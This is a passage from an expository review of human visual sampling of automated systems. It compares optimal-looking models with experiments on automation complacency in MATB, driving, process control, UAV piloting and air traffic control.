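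A close fit doesn't show that people were looking optimally, because the SEEV model includes two factors, salience and effort, that can make looking suboptimal. To use SEEV as a benchmark, an analyst has to drop salience, count effort only as the time it takes, and set expectancy and value without using the looks being judged. That last step is difficult. Jokinen, Kujala and Oulasvirta (2020), in *Multitasking in Driving as Optimal Adaptation Under Uncertainty*, count it as a drawback that experts must set expectancy and value by rules of thumb. The factors also overlap. Eisma and colleagues point out that a faster pointer has higher bandwidth and is more salient, and that people may also think it is more important. A regression on looks will therefore have trouble separating the factors.

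### Valuing a look by what it changes

Another line of work replaces the ratings with a simulated person who has several tasks to do. In *Eye Movements for Reward Maximization*, Sprague and Ballard (2003) gave each possible eye movement a value equal to the expected loss from uncertainty if the person did not make it. The simulated person then makes the movement with the highest value. The principle is the same as in Sheridan's model of the supervisor, but applied to several tasks that compete for the same person's gaze.

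An example with invented numbers shows how the rule works. A pedestrian thinks there is a 20% chance of an obstacle ahead. A collision loses 10 points and a swerve loses 1. Without looking, the best choice is to swerve. After a look, the pedestrian swerves only if the obstacle is there and loses 0.2 points on average, so the look is worth 0.8. The pedestrian also wants to pick up a piece of litter, worth 1 point, that is equally likely to be on the left or the right. A look at the litter raises the expected gain from 0.5 to 1, so it is worth 0.5. The pedestrian should therefore look for the obstacle first. If the chance of an obstacle were only 5%, the best choice without looking would be to walk straight on, and a look would be worth 0.45. The pedestrian should then look at the litter first, even though a collision is still ten times as bad as missing the litter.

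Sprague, Ballard and Robinson (2007), in *Modeling Embodied Visual Behaviors*, put such a pedestrian, named Walter, on a virtual pavement. Walter had to follow the pavement, avoid blue obstacles and collect purple litter. He could move his gaze every 300 milliseconds, about as often as people do, and each look could serve only one task. He looked wherever a look would most reduce the risk of losing reward. In the earlier paper's simulations, this rule did better than looking at each task in turn.

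Sprague and colleagues then recorded the eye movements of one person doing the same job in virtual reality and reported that the main features of the model appeared in the human data. With only one participant, the study shows that the model can behave plausibly, but not how close people generally come to the optimum.

Walter's programmers gave him a good knowledge of his world, but people have to learn about theirs. Researchers seldom know how uncertain someone is during an everyday task. *Computational elements of natural vision*, a 2025 review, gives the example of a cricketer judging where a ball will bounce. Researchers can instead generate events in a laboratory and control their timing.

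Hoppe and Rothkopf (2016), in *Learning rational temporal eye movement strategies*, report that people learned to time their eye movements efficiently, spending more time looking at places where events were short and therefore easy to miss. According to *Eye movements in dynamic environments*, which covers the same work, a Bayesian learner fully explains how people's eye movements changed. This kind of model updates its estimates of the events with each observation.

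The equal-loss condition gives the same advice, except when a person can make few looks overall. Take two equally important tasks with windows of 5 and 10 seconds. If a person can make 0.6 looks per second in total, the task with the shorter window should get 0.35 looks per second and the other 0.25. At a total of 0.2, the order reverses, to 0.09 and 0.11. A busy person should look less often at the task with shorter events, because most looks there will not catch an event in time. It would be useful to know whether people also make this reversal, since operators under heavy load tend to be the ones accused of complacency.

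Other evidence suggests that people can learn to look well. *Learning Where to Look for a Hidden Target* (Chukoskie, Snider and colleagues, 2014) found that people searching for a target eventually approached the performance of an ideal observer, as did a reinforcement-learning model, which learns by trial and error from rewards. Searchers like these can learn which looks succeed. MATB participants were not told about their misses, so the same ability would have helped them much less.

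### Glances away from the road

The most detailed comparisons between people and a computed looking policy come from driving. Jokinen, Kujala and Oulasvirta's model has three parts, each trained by reinforcement learning. One steers the car and loses reward when the car leaves its lane. Another searches a screen inside the car and gains reward for finding a target quickly. The third, a supervisor, decides which of the other two may use the eyes. While the eyes are on the screen, the driving part estimates the car's position from its last known state, and the estimate becomes less certain as the glance continues. This lowers the expected value of the driving task until the supervisor does better by returning the eyes to the road.

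Twelve experienced drivers did the same two tasks in a simulator, at a fixed 60 or 120 km/h. They searched for a three-letter string among six or nine on a seven-inch screen, too far below the road for them to watch both. They were told to stay in the centre lane as accurately as possible while they searched. The researchers set one steering-noise parameter by hand so that the model's driving was reliable but not perfect. They took the other parameters from the literature or the task, and fitted none to the drivers' data.

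The model reproduced the pattern across conditions. Its predictions accounted for 95% of the variation in average search time, 93% in the number of glances at the screen and 80% in their duration. It got the direction of the difference wrong in 8 of 60 comparisons between pairs of conditions. The absolute errors were considerable, however, and the model was faster than the people. Predicted glance durations were off by 0.33 seconds on average, or 29%, and search times by 1.31 seconds, or 43%.

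Jokinen and colleagues attribute the gap to human limits that they had left out, and mention that people may deliberate before confirming an answer. This seems likely, but the added limit needs independent evidence. When people fall short of a computed optimum, a researcher can conclude either that they behaved suboptimally or that the model lacks one of their limits. If the second conclusion is always available, no behaviour can count as suboptimal, and a charge of complacency, which was once hard to refute, becomes just as hard to prove.

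Speed had no significant overall effect on how long drivers glanced away from the road, even though a car drifts further in the same time at 120 km/h than at 60. Instead, the car's position in the lane varied more at the higher speed, by about 6 centimetres. Whether this was a mistake depends on how drift is penalised. Drivers who took the instruction literally should have shortened their glances, but the model penalises drift only when the car leaves the lane, and by that standard the extra drift hardly mattered.

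Explicit payoffs remove this ambiguity. *Strategic Adaptation to Task Characteristics, Incentives, and Individual Differences in Dual-Tasking* describes an experiment in which 24 people switched between typing digits and steering a randomly moving cursor. Different reward functions specified how much the cursor mattered, so the researchers could compute the best division of attention from the same payoffs the participants received.

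### Glances with lane centring switched on

*Predicting Multitasking in Manual and Automated Driving with Optimal Supervisory Control* (Jokinen, Ebel and Kujala, 2025) extends the driving model with curves, variable speed and an automated lane-centring system that steers the car towards the middle of its lane. With lane centring on, the expected value of driving falls more slowly during a glance at the screen, so the supervisor allows longer glances. The model predicts that at low speed the system may steer slightly better alone than with a driver whose vision is imperfect.

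The researchers tuned this version to the earlier simulator data by adjusting its noise parameters and giving driving rewards five times the weight of search rewards. It then accounted for 89% of the variation in glance duration, up from 80%, but only 53% of the variation in lane position, down from 88%. They kept those settings for a test on real roads, using 27,676 sequences of touchscreen use from more than 100 Mercedes-Benz test vehicles. Drivers looked at the screen for longer when lane centring was on and for less time at higher speeds. The model predicted both effects and accounted for 97% of the variation.

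That figure is less impressive than it sounds because it is based on only six points, the averages for three speed ranges with the system on and off. The paper calls the remaining errors slight, but also gives a root-mean-square error of 1.7 without a unit. If the unit is seconds, the errors are large for glances at a screen. In the real cars, adaptive cruise control also controlled the speed whenever lane centring was on, so the longer glances may not be due to lane centring alone.

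Still, self-satisfaction isn't needed to explain longer glances away from the road, because a simulated agent that only maximises its reward makes them too. Jokinen and colleagues say explicitly that the theory doesn't make multitasking at the wheel rational or safe in itself. It assumes that drivers who have chosen to use the screen adapt as well as they can within their limits. And since the researchers tuned the weight on driving, a match with human glances can't show that drivers put the right value on staying in lane. Carbonell's fitted costs had the same weakness.

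### Different answers for the same display

An altimeter that an autopilot holds steady is a good test of how far the models disagree.

| Model | What the analyst must know | How often to look at the steady altimeter |
|---|---|---|
| Bandwidth | How fast the reading can change | Almost never |
| Carbonell's queue | The reading's variation and limits, the cost of passing them, and how uncertainty grows | Now and then, and more often if the cost is high |
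| Failure and cost | Failure rate, detection window, cost of a miss, and the other tasks or the cost of a look | Anything from once per window to never |
| SEEV | Ratings for four factors, and their weights | Fairly often, if high value outweighs low expectancy |
| Learned policy | A simulation of every task, the rewards, and the limits of eyes and memory | Depends on how often the autopilot failed during training |

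The bandwidth model requires the least information but gives the most dangerous answer. The failure and cost models require a failure rate, which may be very hard to estimate for a reliable machine, but an analyst can see how the answer changes with that rate. SEEV can give the altimeter a sensible share of looks, but only because someone has judged the altimeter important. SEEV also gives only shares, so to get a sampling rate the analyst must still know how many looks the person makes in total and include everything else the person could be looking at.

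Learned policies require the fewest judgements about looking itself, since nobody has to specify when the eyes should move, but modellers still have to decide what to simulate. If an autopilot never fails in training, checking it for failures does not increase the policy's reward, however bad a failure would be. The 2025 driving model trained with imperfect vision, noisy steering and lane centring that could make errors. But its simulated roads had no other traffic, and lane centring never cut out partway through a drive. Glances that are optimal on those roads could be far too long in a car whose lane centring can stop without warning.

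## Benchmarks computed for complacency experiments

Nasrine Bagheri and Greg Jamieson of the University of Toronto published two papers in 2004 that took up Moray and Inagaki's challenge. In the first they repeated the 1993 MATB experiment with an eye tracker, and in the second they calculated how often people should have looked. A group in Berlin later applied Moray's idea to people deciding whether to accept a computer's diagnosis of a fault.

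### The MATB experiment with an eye tracker

Parasuraman and colleagues had watched their participants informally on video and seen no systematic difference in where the two groups looked. Bagheri and Jamieson measured where their participants looked. They describe the experiment in *Considering Subjective Trust and Monitoring Behavior in Assessing Automation-Induced "Complacency"*, in the 2004 proceedings of the HPSAA II conference on human performance and automation, edited by Dennis Vincenzi and colleagues.

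Twenty-four people who had never used MATB trained for ten minutes and then did all three tasks for twelve ten-minute blocks. The automation's reliability stayed at 87.5% for six of them (the constant-high group) and at 56.25% for another six (the constant-low group). For the other twelve, reliability alternated between these levels, starting high for half of them and low for the rest. As in the original, a failure lasted ten seconds and participants received no notice when they missed one. The eye tracker recorded gaze 30 times per second, and the researchers calculated the average time between looks at each task's window.

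The constant-high group detected a smaller share of failures than any other group and went longest between looks at the gauges. Both differences were significant. Across all groups, people who went longer between looks detected fewer failures (r = −0.57). Tracking and fuel scores again did not differ significantly.

The constant-low group looked at the gauges about as often as the alternating groups and detected about as many failures. This was surprising because in 1993 the two halves of the constant-reliability group had performed about equally badly. Bagheri and Jamieson suspected that their procedure differed from the original in some detail missing from the published accounts. If the newer result is more accurate, people watch a less reliable machine more closely, as they should according to the cost models.

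Bagheri and Jamieson also compared the groups in blocks where the automation was 87.5% reliable. The alternating groups detected significantly more failures than the constant-high group, although everyone had two failures to catch. Bagheri and Jamieson concluded that the rarity of failures could not by itself explain the constant-high group's poor detection. Their conclusion holds for the failure rate in the current block, but people can only estimate that rate from what they have seen. Someone who has just dealt with a run of failures has good reason to keep checking often for a while, even if the automation has since become more reliable.

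### Looking that recovered over time

In the constant-high group, the time between looks at the gauges grew over the first three blocks and then shrank towards that of the other groups. Bagheri and Jamieson gave this a lot of weight because researchers had expected complacency to develop through long experience with a reliable machine, and people who started looking more often after half an hour did not seem complacent in this sense.

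Participants rated their trust in the automation on a ten-point scale after each half-hour session, and the ratings did not differ significantly between groups or change over time. People who trusted the automation more tended to look less often (r = 0.34 between trust and time between looks) and detect fewer failures (r = −0.39), so trust seemed to matter, but excessive trust did not seem to distinguish the constant-high group. That group also had the least confidence in its own monitoring, though the difference between groups fell just short of significance. Bagheri and Jamieson suggested that these participants, who met few failures and knew the automation was imperfect, may have suspected that they were missing some and started looking more often.

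This explanation is plausible, but the statistical evidence for it is weak. The time between looks changed significantly over the twelve blocks across all participants, but the change did not differ significantly between groups. The evidence that only the constant-high group recovered is therefore the shape of its average line, which is based on at most six people. The researchers estimated that the comparison of trust had a power of only 0.3, so it would probably have missed a real difference.

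About a third of the eye-tracking data also seems to be missing. Twenty-four people over twelve blocks should give 288 observations, but the correlation between looking and detection uses 189. The degrees of freedom in the test of looking over time are also 99 too low. Neither paper explains the gap.

### A sampling model for the three tasks

Bagheri and Jamieson built the model in *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* to judge whether the constant-high group had looked too little.

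The model's three unknowns are x, y and z, the sampling rates for the monitoring, tracking and fuel windows. A person can look at only one window at a time. Moray had put the shortest practical look at half a second for experienced operators, but Bagheri and Jamieson allowed one second because these participants were novices. The three rates can therefore add up to no more than one look per second.

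Each window then needs a cost that depends on how often the person looks at it. For monitoring, the cost is the share of automation failures missed. For tracking, it is the share of time the target spends outside its rectangle, and for fuel, the share of time the tanks are outside their limits. All three costs run from 1, when the person never looks, to 0, when the person looks once every second. Because participants had been told that the tasks were equally important, the model adds the costs without weighting them:

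minimise C₁(x) + C₂(y) + C₃(z), subject to x + y + z ≤ 1

To find the shape of each curve, the researchers ran pilot sessions in which people looked at one window at a time, to the beat of a metronome. The researchers tested three rates per window. For monitoring, they repeated the test with the first look at each possible second of the interval, to average out lucky and unlucky starts. A rate of one look every ten seconds, for example, would need ten tests. Five people did the tracking sessions, for five minutes at each rate. Three people did the fuel sessions, with four ten-minute blocks at each rate. The fuel results fluctuated widely because fuel management depends heavily on the strategy a person adopts.

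The researchers assumed that each curve was S-shaped, nearly flat at both ends and steep in the middle. They fitted each curve through the result for the middle rate, using a slope estimated from the pilot data, and then checked whether it came close enough to the results for the other two rates. If it did not, they repeated the process with new rates. For the monitoring curve, they also compared the curve's predictions with further test results, and the two were very close.

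Any additional look lowers the total cost, so the best plan uses the full allowance of one look per second. The table shows the best way to divide these looks when the automation is 87.5% reliable.

| Window | Best rate (looks per second) | Best time between looks | How participants compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring (automated) | 0.232 | 4.3 seconds | Constant-high group looked too seldom; alternating groups did not differ significantly from the optimum |
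| Tracking (manual) | 0.651 | 1.5 seconds | All groups tended to look too seldom |
| Fuel (manual) | 0.117 | 8.5 seconds | All groups tended to look too often |

For automation that is 56.25% reliable, the best rates are almost identical, at 0.228, 0.654 and 0.118.

### The reanalysis

Bagheri and Jamieson used the cost curves to calculate the cost of each participant's actual sampling rates. The constant-high group had a significantly higher overall cost than any other group, and the extra cost came from the monitoring window. Reliability had no significant effect on the cost of sampling the other two windows. Overall, all four groups except the alternating group that started with low reliability did significantly worse than the optimum.

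The monitoring cost for the constant-high group rose over the first three blocks and then fell. By the eighth block it was comparable to the other groups' and approaching the optimum. Bagheri and Jamieson again concluded from this that complacency was not the right explanation, even though the group had looked less than the model prescribed.

That conclusion fits poorly with the reason for building the model. By Moray's definition, a person is complacent whenever they sample below the normative rate, whether the shortfall is growing or shrinking. If the model is right, the constant-high group was complacent, most clearly around the third block, and later became less so. Bagheri and Jamieson concluded the opposite because they also required complacency to get worse with experience, a requirement that comes from theories about its cause.

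The group's detection stayed significantly below that of the other groups even as its looking recovered. By the end, these participants may have been looking nearly as often as everyone else but catching fewer failures. They may sometimes have looked at a displaced pointer without noticing it, but each person had only two failures to catch per block, so any estimate for the last few blocks is rough.

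The tests against the optimum also understate the uncertainty. The test of the constant-high group's monitoring has 45 degrees of freedom, although the group had only six members, so it must treat each person's blocks as independent observations. But blocks from the same person tend to be similar. Because the true uncertainty is larger, the alternating groups' failure to differ significantly from the optimum is weak evidence that they monitored at the optimal rate.

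### Why reliability drops out

The optimum is nearly the same for both levels of reliability because the monitoring cost is the share of failures missed, not the number. A person who looks every 4.3 seconds has the same chance of catching a given failure whether two or seven occur in the next ten minutes. The pilot sessions therefore produced almost the same curve at both levels, and the rest of the calculation was identical. The small difference between 0.232 and 0.228 is presumably due to chance variation in those sessions.

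In the model, missing every failure in a block is as bad as leaving the target outside its rectangle for the whole block. That penalty is divided among seven failures with the less reliable automation and two with the more reliable automation, so each miss counts 3.5 times as much when the automation is more reliable. This exactly cancels the effect of failures being rarer. The assumption is odd, because an engine fault in an aircraft does not become more damaging when the automation has dealt with the previous ones.

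A fixed cost per miss would change the optimal rate considerably. Suppose that 0.232 looks per second is optimal for seven failures per block, that looks occur at random, and that the cost of a look stays the same. Under the cost model with a ten-second window, cutting the failures to two lowers the optimal rate by ln(7/2)/10, or about 0.125 looks per second. The ideal observer would then look every 9.4 seconds on average and miss 34% of failures, compared with 10% at the original rate. These figures are only illustrative, but they show that the constant-high group could have looked less than half as often as the published optimum without being complacent.

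The researchers' choice has some justification, since the original experimenters scored monitoring by percentage detected. If participants understood "equally important" as equal weight for three percentage scores, the model captures their task, and the benchmark shows who fell short of the best possible score in that experiment. But because the benchmark is the same at any reliability short of perfect, we can't use it to determine whether a more reliable machine deserves less attention.

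Bagheri and Jamieson noted that looking every 4.3 seconds is much less rewarding with two failures per block than with seven, since the person finds nothing wrong on far more looks. They cited a 1963 proposal by Harry Jerison and J. Wing that detecting a signal reinforces the habit of looking for it, and suggested that MATB itself might therefore train people with reliable automation to look less. The model includes the drawback of "looking for nothing" only indirectly, as the chance of missing something in another window.

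The researchers also concluded that people sampling at the optimal rates could do nearly perfectly on all three tasks, and would catch almost every malfunction even without automated monitoring. They questioned whether MATB needed the automation at all, and suggested that less reliable automation might work better because it would reward people for looking. Less reliable automation would be a strange recommendation for a cockpit, but the criticism of the test is fair. If one person can comfortably do everything by hand, the experiment does not resemble the situations in which people usually install automation.

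### Other assumptions behind the optimum

The figure of 4.3 seconds holds only if people never look away from the three windows. In the experiment, participants often looked down at the keyboard to operate the controls. Bagheri and Jamieson accepted that nobody could achieve the optimum in practice and intended it as a reference for comparing strategies. If a participant spent a fifth of the time looking at the keys, the three rates could add up to only 0.8 looks per second, so some shortfall against the published figures would be unavoidable. Comparisons between groups are safer than comparisons with the optimum, as long as all the groups spent about the same time looking at the keyboard.

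The assumed length of a look matters just as much, because the best plan uses every available look, so the limit on looks per second sets the total number of looks. With half-second looks, the limit would be two per second and the best rates would be higher, by an amount that depends on the curves.

Weighting the tasks equally also produces an odd result for tracking. Participants in every group tended to look at the tracking window less often than the model prescribed. In Moray's terms, they were complacent about a task they were doing by hand, with no automation to rely on. It seems more likely, though, that the benchmark is too demanding. People can probably follow a drifting target partly with peripheral vision, and participants may have cared less about tracking, and more about fuel, than equal weighting implies.

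The shape of the monitoring curve is also a problem. The S-shape implies that the first few looks per minute catch almost nothing, which makes sense for steering. But if a single look is enough to notice a displaced pointer, even one look every 100 seconds should catch 10% of failures that last ten seconds. Regular looks every ten seconds would catch them all, so there would be no reason to look every 4.3 seconds. The model's curve is more reasonable if people need two looks within the ten seconds to be sure that a moving pointer has shifted, and the optimal interval of 4.3 seconds does provide at least two.

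The metronome introduces a bias in the other direction, because people doing three tasks look at irregular intervals. Random looks at 0.232 per second would miss about 10% of failures, while in the metronome-paced sessions this rate appeared to catch nearly all of them. The model therefore underestimates how many failures irregular observers will miss at a given average rate, even at the recommended rate.

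Bagheri and Jamieson discussed some of these limits. They expected people to check the fuel more often when a tank was close to its limit. Their model did not allow for this, though one like Carbonell's would. They also noted that people tend to look more often just after using a control, until its effects have settled. Their pilot sessions, they added, involved few people and few rates.

### Applying the optimum to the 1993 results

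The model gives a rough way to judge the original experiment. The constant-reliability group's detection rate corresponds to about one random look every 25 seconds, assuming a look always reveals any failure in progress. That is about a sixth of the optimal rate in Bagheri and Jamieson's model, and well below the one look every 9.4 seconds from the illustration with a fixed penalty per miss.

The gap looks large enough to remain despite most of the objections above, but it depends heavily on the value of a miss. In the same illustration, one look every 25 seconds would be optimal for participants with two failures per block if each miss mattered about half as much as the model's equal weighting implies. A lower weight is plausible because the 1993 participants were told to focus on tracking and fuel management once the software took over the monitoring. Participants in the replication, however,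 were told that all three tasks were equally important.

Participants with seven failures per block detected about the same share of failures as the other half of the group, but their looking would be optimal only if a miss mattered about a seventh as much. No single value for a miss makes both halves optimal, so on these assumptions at least one half was looking at the wrong rate. The participants with the less reliable machine are more likely to have been complacent, which is the reverse of what the usual account of automation complacency would suggest. The replication suggests the opposite, since its constant-low group watched the gauges closely, and with such small groups it is hard to know which result to believe.

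### Complete verification of a diagnosis

Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey, in Berlin, measured checking in a different way in an experiment published in 2008. Their 24 participants worked on a process control simulation with a decision aid that diagnosed faults and recommended what to do about them. The researchers recorded what information each person examined before accepting the aid's advice, and compared it with the information needed to verify that advice fully.

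They found clear evidence of insufficient checking. People who followed a false recommendation tended to have checked little, though checking little did not always lead to an error. Participants who had experienced failures of the aid during training later checked more thoroughly, but still not completely.

A companion study, *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008), describes the method more fully. Engineering students supervised the life-support system of a simulated spacecraft. When something broke, a diagnostic aid usually sounded an alarm, named the fault and listed the steps for managing it. The students could check the diagnosis against tank levels, gas flows and a graph of recent readings. Each appeared only after a mouse click and vanished after ten seconds, so the computer could log exactly which readings a student had opened, without an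 eye tracker.

For every diagnosis, Bahner and colleagues listed the readings needed to verify it. They called the full list a "normative model" and cited Moray and Inagaki for the idea. The verification score was the share of the listed readings that the student opened between acknowledging the alarm and ordering the repair. A score of 0 meant extreme complacency, and 1 meant none.

The verification score is a different kind of norm from an optimal sampling rate. Moray's ideal observer weighs the chance of a failure, the burden of looking and the harm of missing the failure. The verification score leaves out all three, and requires the same readings whether the aid is wrong half the time or once in a thousand. The score cannot exceed 1, so it can reveal complacent checking but not sceptical checking, and a person who opens every reading for a nearly infallible aid gets a perfect score.

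A small calculation shows how much the two standards can differ. By the time the aid gave its one false diagnosis, students who had experienced no failures in training had seen 21 correct diagnoses in a row. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way to estimate the chance of something that has not yet happened, puts the chance of an error on the next diagnosis at 1 in 23. Suppose that verification takes five readings, that opening each reading counts as a loss of 1 and a wrong repair as a loss of 100, and that the most informative reading would expose 70% of false diagnoses. Opening that reading reduces the expected loss from a wrong repair by about 3. Opening the other four would reduce it by only about 1.3 more, while adding a loss of 4. The optimal strategy is therefore to open one reading and accept the advice, which earns a verification score of 0.2.

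If the loss from a wrong repair were more than about 307 times the loss from opening one reading, opening all five would be optimal and the two standards would coincide. For a real life-support system the loss would surely be much greater than that, so it is sensible to demand complete verification. The students in the experiment, however, received €40 for taking part, whether or not the fictional crew stayed safe. The experimenters had explicitly warned them that the aid could fail and told them to check it, so there is a good case that they broke an instruction, but it is harder to say whether they checked less than was optimal.

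The standard of completeness has practical advantages. A researcher can work out from the simulation's design which readings verify a diagnosis, without estimating how likely a failure is or how much it would matter. The alarm also signals when to check, so the researcher doesn't need to calculate a rate. The MATB model, by contrast, needed pilot sessions, a limit on looks per second and assumed curves to produce its figure of 4.3 seconds.

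### Checking everything and still being wrong

On average, the students opened 60% of the readings they needed. When the aid misdiagnosed the last fault, 74% of them ordered the wrong repair. These students had opened 49% of the relevant readings over the first nine faults, compared with 89% for those who caught the error. The verification score therefore helps predict who will accept a wrong diagnosis, even if it does not measure how far a student's checking is from optimal.

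About a fifth of the participants who ordered the wrong repair had opened every reading they needed to prove the diagnosis wrong. By the researchers' standard, they were not complacent. They may have misunderstood the readings, or opened them out of habit without comparing them with the diagnosis. Counting clicks cannot distinguish these cases from proper checking.

The study also measured how closely people watched the system when the aid reported nothing wrong. In training, the aid had missed two of ten faults for half the students and had worked perfectly for the others. In the two minutes before a fault, the first group opened about 19 readings per minute and the second about 14. Bahner and colleagues treated fewer readings as a sign of more complacency, but they had no normative figure for this measure, so the difference could mean that the second group was complacent or that the first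 was sceptical. Moray and Inagaki had found the same ambiguity in the MATB results.

When the aid first failed to raise an alarm in the test, 80% of the students who had never experienced a missed alarm failed to respond before the system reached an extremely critical state, compared with 18% of the others. At the second missed alarm, the figures were 22% and 18%, so one missed alarm was apparently enough to close most of the gap. But missed alarms in training did not make people verify diagnoses more thoroughly. In earlier work by Manzey, Bahner and Hüper, false diagnoses had the opposite effects, increasing the verification of diagnoses but not the checking of the system between alarms. People seem to adjust their checking to the particular function that has failed.

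The Berlin group continued to study the effect of experience. In *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey varied how long people worked with a similar aid before it failed, and whether the failure was their first or second. In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) reported two experiments on the effects of experience and of how much of the work the aid took over. A standard of completeness is hard to apply to experience, because the readings needed to verify a diagnosis are the same however long the aid has worked without fault. An ideal observer who had to estimate the aid's reliability from its record, however, would check less as the faultless hours accumulated, and more after the first failure.

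## The case that reduced looking is rational calibration

Operators may already behave much like that ideal observer, learning how often a system fails and how much attention their other tasks need, and dividing their looks accordingly. On this view, a pilot who rarely checks a reliable autopilot is using the same skill as one who often checks an unreliable one. That skill is calibration, which means matching how often one looks to how often the system's true properties warrant looking. Even a well-calibrated pilot would occasionally miss a failure, because no one can watch everything at once.

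Moray and Inagaki's argument supports this view, because an optimal observer also looks less at a reliable system. Sheridan's model of a supervisor has the same implication, since a look is worth little when it is unlikely to change what the supervisor does. Parasuraman and Manzey accept part of the argument, since they include a benchmark in their definition of complacency and trace complacency to competition from manual tasks. They also conclude that complacency affects experts as well as novices and that simple practice does not remove it. These findings fit both complacency and rational calibration, since practice should not remove a way of looking that is already optimal.

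Some of the evidence for complacency fits calibration equally well. Merritt and colleagues' 2019 questionnaire paper, *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, says that complacency is more likely with highly reliable systems, which also warrant the fewest looks. It cites a study in which people detected more failures when the automation was less reliable, but still fewer than under manual control. A calibrated observer could produce the same ordering, because even poor automation leaves fewer failures to find than no automation does.

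### Looking and the reliability of alerts

Wickens, Dixon and colleagues (2005), in *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, measured where 39 student pilots looked while flying a simulated unmanned aircraft. The pilots flew to a series of targets and reported on them, searched a camera image for small camouflaged objects on the way, and watched gauges for system failures, ten of which occurred. One group had no help with the gauges. The other three had an auditory alert, which was perfect for one group, prone to false alarms for another, and prone to misses for the last.

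Unlike the MATB participants, these pilots could learn about their own misses. If a pilot had not reported a failure after 30 seconds, the screen flashed red and an alarm sounded. The experimenters also told pilots whether their alert was perfect and, if not, which kind of error to expect more often.

The table gives the results for periods of low workload.

| Alert | Failures left for the pilot to find unprompted | Share of time looking at the gauges | Share of time looking at the camera image | Camouflaged objects found |
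|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 13.0% | 50.0% | 89% |
| Perfect | 0 | 5.7% | 58.7% | 82% |
| Prone to false alarms | 1 | 11.3% | 56.4% | 75% |
| Prone to misses | 3 | 18.6% | 45.5% | 61% |

Pilots with the miss-prone alert spent more than three times as much of their time looking at the gauges as those with the perfect alert. The two imperfect alerts had the same nominal reliability of 60%, so the pilots were responding to the kind of error as well as the number of errors. This response is sensible because silence from an alert that often misses failures is weak evidence that nothing has failed. Time on the navigation display did not differ significantly between groups, which suggests that the pilots protected their most important task.

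The comparison with the unaided group is harder to explain as calibration. Unaided pilots had ten failures to find and those with the miss-prone alert had three, so no tradeoff between the effort of looking and the harm of missing a failure would justify the unaided pilots looking less. Yet they looked significantly less. The extra looking did not help the miss-prone group. Every group caught all the failures at low workload, but at high workload the miss-prone group caught 58% and the unaided pilots caught 92%. In Moray's terms, the miss-prone group was probably sceptical. It also found the fewest camouflaged objects, although the group differences in that task were only marginally significant.

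Pilots with the false-alarm-prone alert made a different mistake. Although most of their alerts were genuine, they took an average of 16 seconds to look at the gauges when one sounded during busy periods, compared with about 4 seconds for the other two groups with alerts. They caught only 42% of failures at high workload, far fewer than pilots with no alert. The groups had only about ten members each, but overall, the pilots adjusted in roughly the right direction and then overshot.

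Onnasch, Ruff and Manzey (2014) compared more levels of reliability in *Operators' adaptation to imperfect automation*. Four groups had alarms that missed some events, with reliabilities of 68.75%, 75%, 87.5% and 93.75%, and a fifth group had no alarm. All four alarms helped, and the most reliable helped most. People with the least reliable alarm needed more attentional effort, and their relative performance on a concurrent task declined. That alarm missed five times as large a share of events as the best one, so closer monitoring was reasonable. But the researchers reported the added effort and the decline only at the lowest level of reliability, which looks more like a threshold than the gradual change that the random-look model predicts.

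People seem to adjust to reliability less well when they have to tell several systems apart. In *Detecting Automation Failures in a Simulated Supervisory Control Environment* (Foroughi, Sibley and colleagues, 2019), 96 people each monitored three automated displays at once that were 70%, 85% and 95% reliable. They spread their attention about equally over the displays throughout the experiment, and their detection of failures hardly varied with reliability.

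If events were equally common on all three displays, the worst one made six times as many errors as the best. For random looks and equal costs, the equal-loss condition requires the looking rates for those two displays to differ by ln(6)/w. With a ten-second window, that is 0.18 looks per second, or about 11 a minute. Foroughi and colleagues concluded that people start by trusting or distrusting a system as a whole. A defender of calibration could answer that nobody can learn three separate failure rates in one session. If so, the participants were calibrated at best to the average of the three displays, and a designer can't rely on operators to work out which display to watch most.

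### Controllers who missed a conflict

Experienced professionals also look less when automation helps them. In *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, Metzger and Parasuraman (2005) tested fully qualified air traffic controllers in a simulation of Free Flight, a proposed arrangement in which controllers share decisions with pilots. The controllers had an aid that predicted conflicts between aircraft. When it worked reliably, they performed better and had a lower mental workload. In a second experiment the aid was inaccurate, and controllers detected one particular conflict better without it.

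According to Parasuraman and Manzey's review, the controllers who missed the conflict had looked at the radar less often with the aid than when they worked manually. This is good evidence that reduced looking contributed to the misses, and it matters more than most laboratory findings because the participants were professional controllers.

A difference in looking between controllers who missed the conflict and those who caught it is weak evidence of complacency. Even if all the controllers had looked at the optimal rate on average, some would have looked a little less than others by chance, and they would have been more likely to miss the conflict. This comparison therefore can't show that either group looked too little. But the optimal rate for checking the aid might well be high, since a missed conflict could end in a collision.

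### The first failure

People who learn a system's failure rate from experience should respond worst to its first failure after a long run without failures, which researchers call the first-failure effect. The best example so far is the Berlin students whose aid had worked perfectly in training. 80% of them failed the first time the aid missed an alarm, but only 22% failed the second time.

The students' share of misses fell by a factor of almost four after one failure, a larger change than a simple learner would make. Under Laplace's rule, the first failure after a long faultless run roughly doubles the estimated failure rate. In the random-look model, the optimal share of misses is inversely proportional to that rate, so it should halve. The students may have started out more confident in the aid than Laplace's rule assumes, in which case one failure would have raised their estimate of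 the failure rate more. The comparison is only rough, because the students' task differed from the model's in many ways.

The MATB results show the opposite pattern, because the groups in the 1993 experiment diverged only after everyone had met the automation's first failures. Learning could explain this too. MATB participants had trained by hand and knew that the automation was imperfect, so the first failure did not follow a faultless run. Their estimates of the failure rate may have started high and then fallen. But if learning can explain both a poor response to the first failure and a good one, neither strongly supports it unless researchers measure what people expected beforehand.

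A first failure can also change behaviour only in people who notice it. In *Near-Perfect Automation* (Foroughi, Devlin and colleagues, 2021), 73 people monitored three search feeds for 40 minutes, during which the automation made one miss and one false alarm. Only 34% of participants caught the miss, while 67% caught the false alarm. Trust in the automation fell among people who detected the failures and rose among those who did not.

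### Trust as a predictor of looking

Researchers often treat trust as the link between a system's record and how closely people watch it. The review *Measurement of Trust in Automation* (2021) reports that people with more trust in automation monitor it less, and cites Hergeth's argument that gaze is a more direct measure of trust than many other behaviours. It also reports that measures based on the location and pattern of eye movements have given inconsistent results. In the MATB replication, trust accounted for only about 12% of the variation in time between looks.

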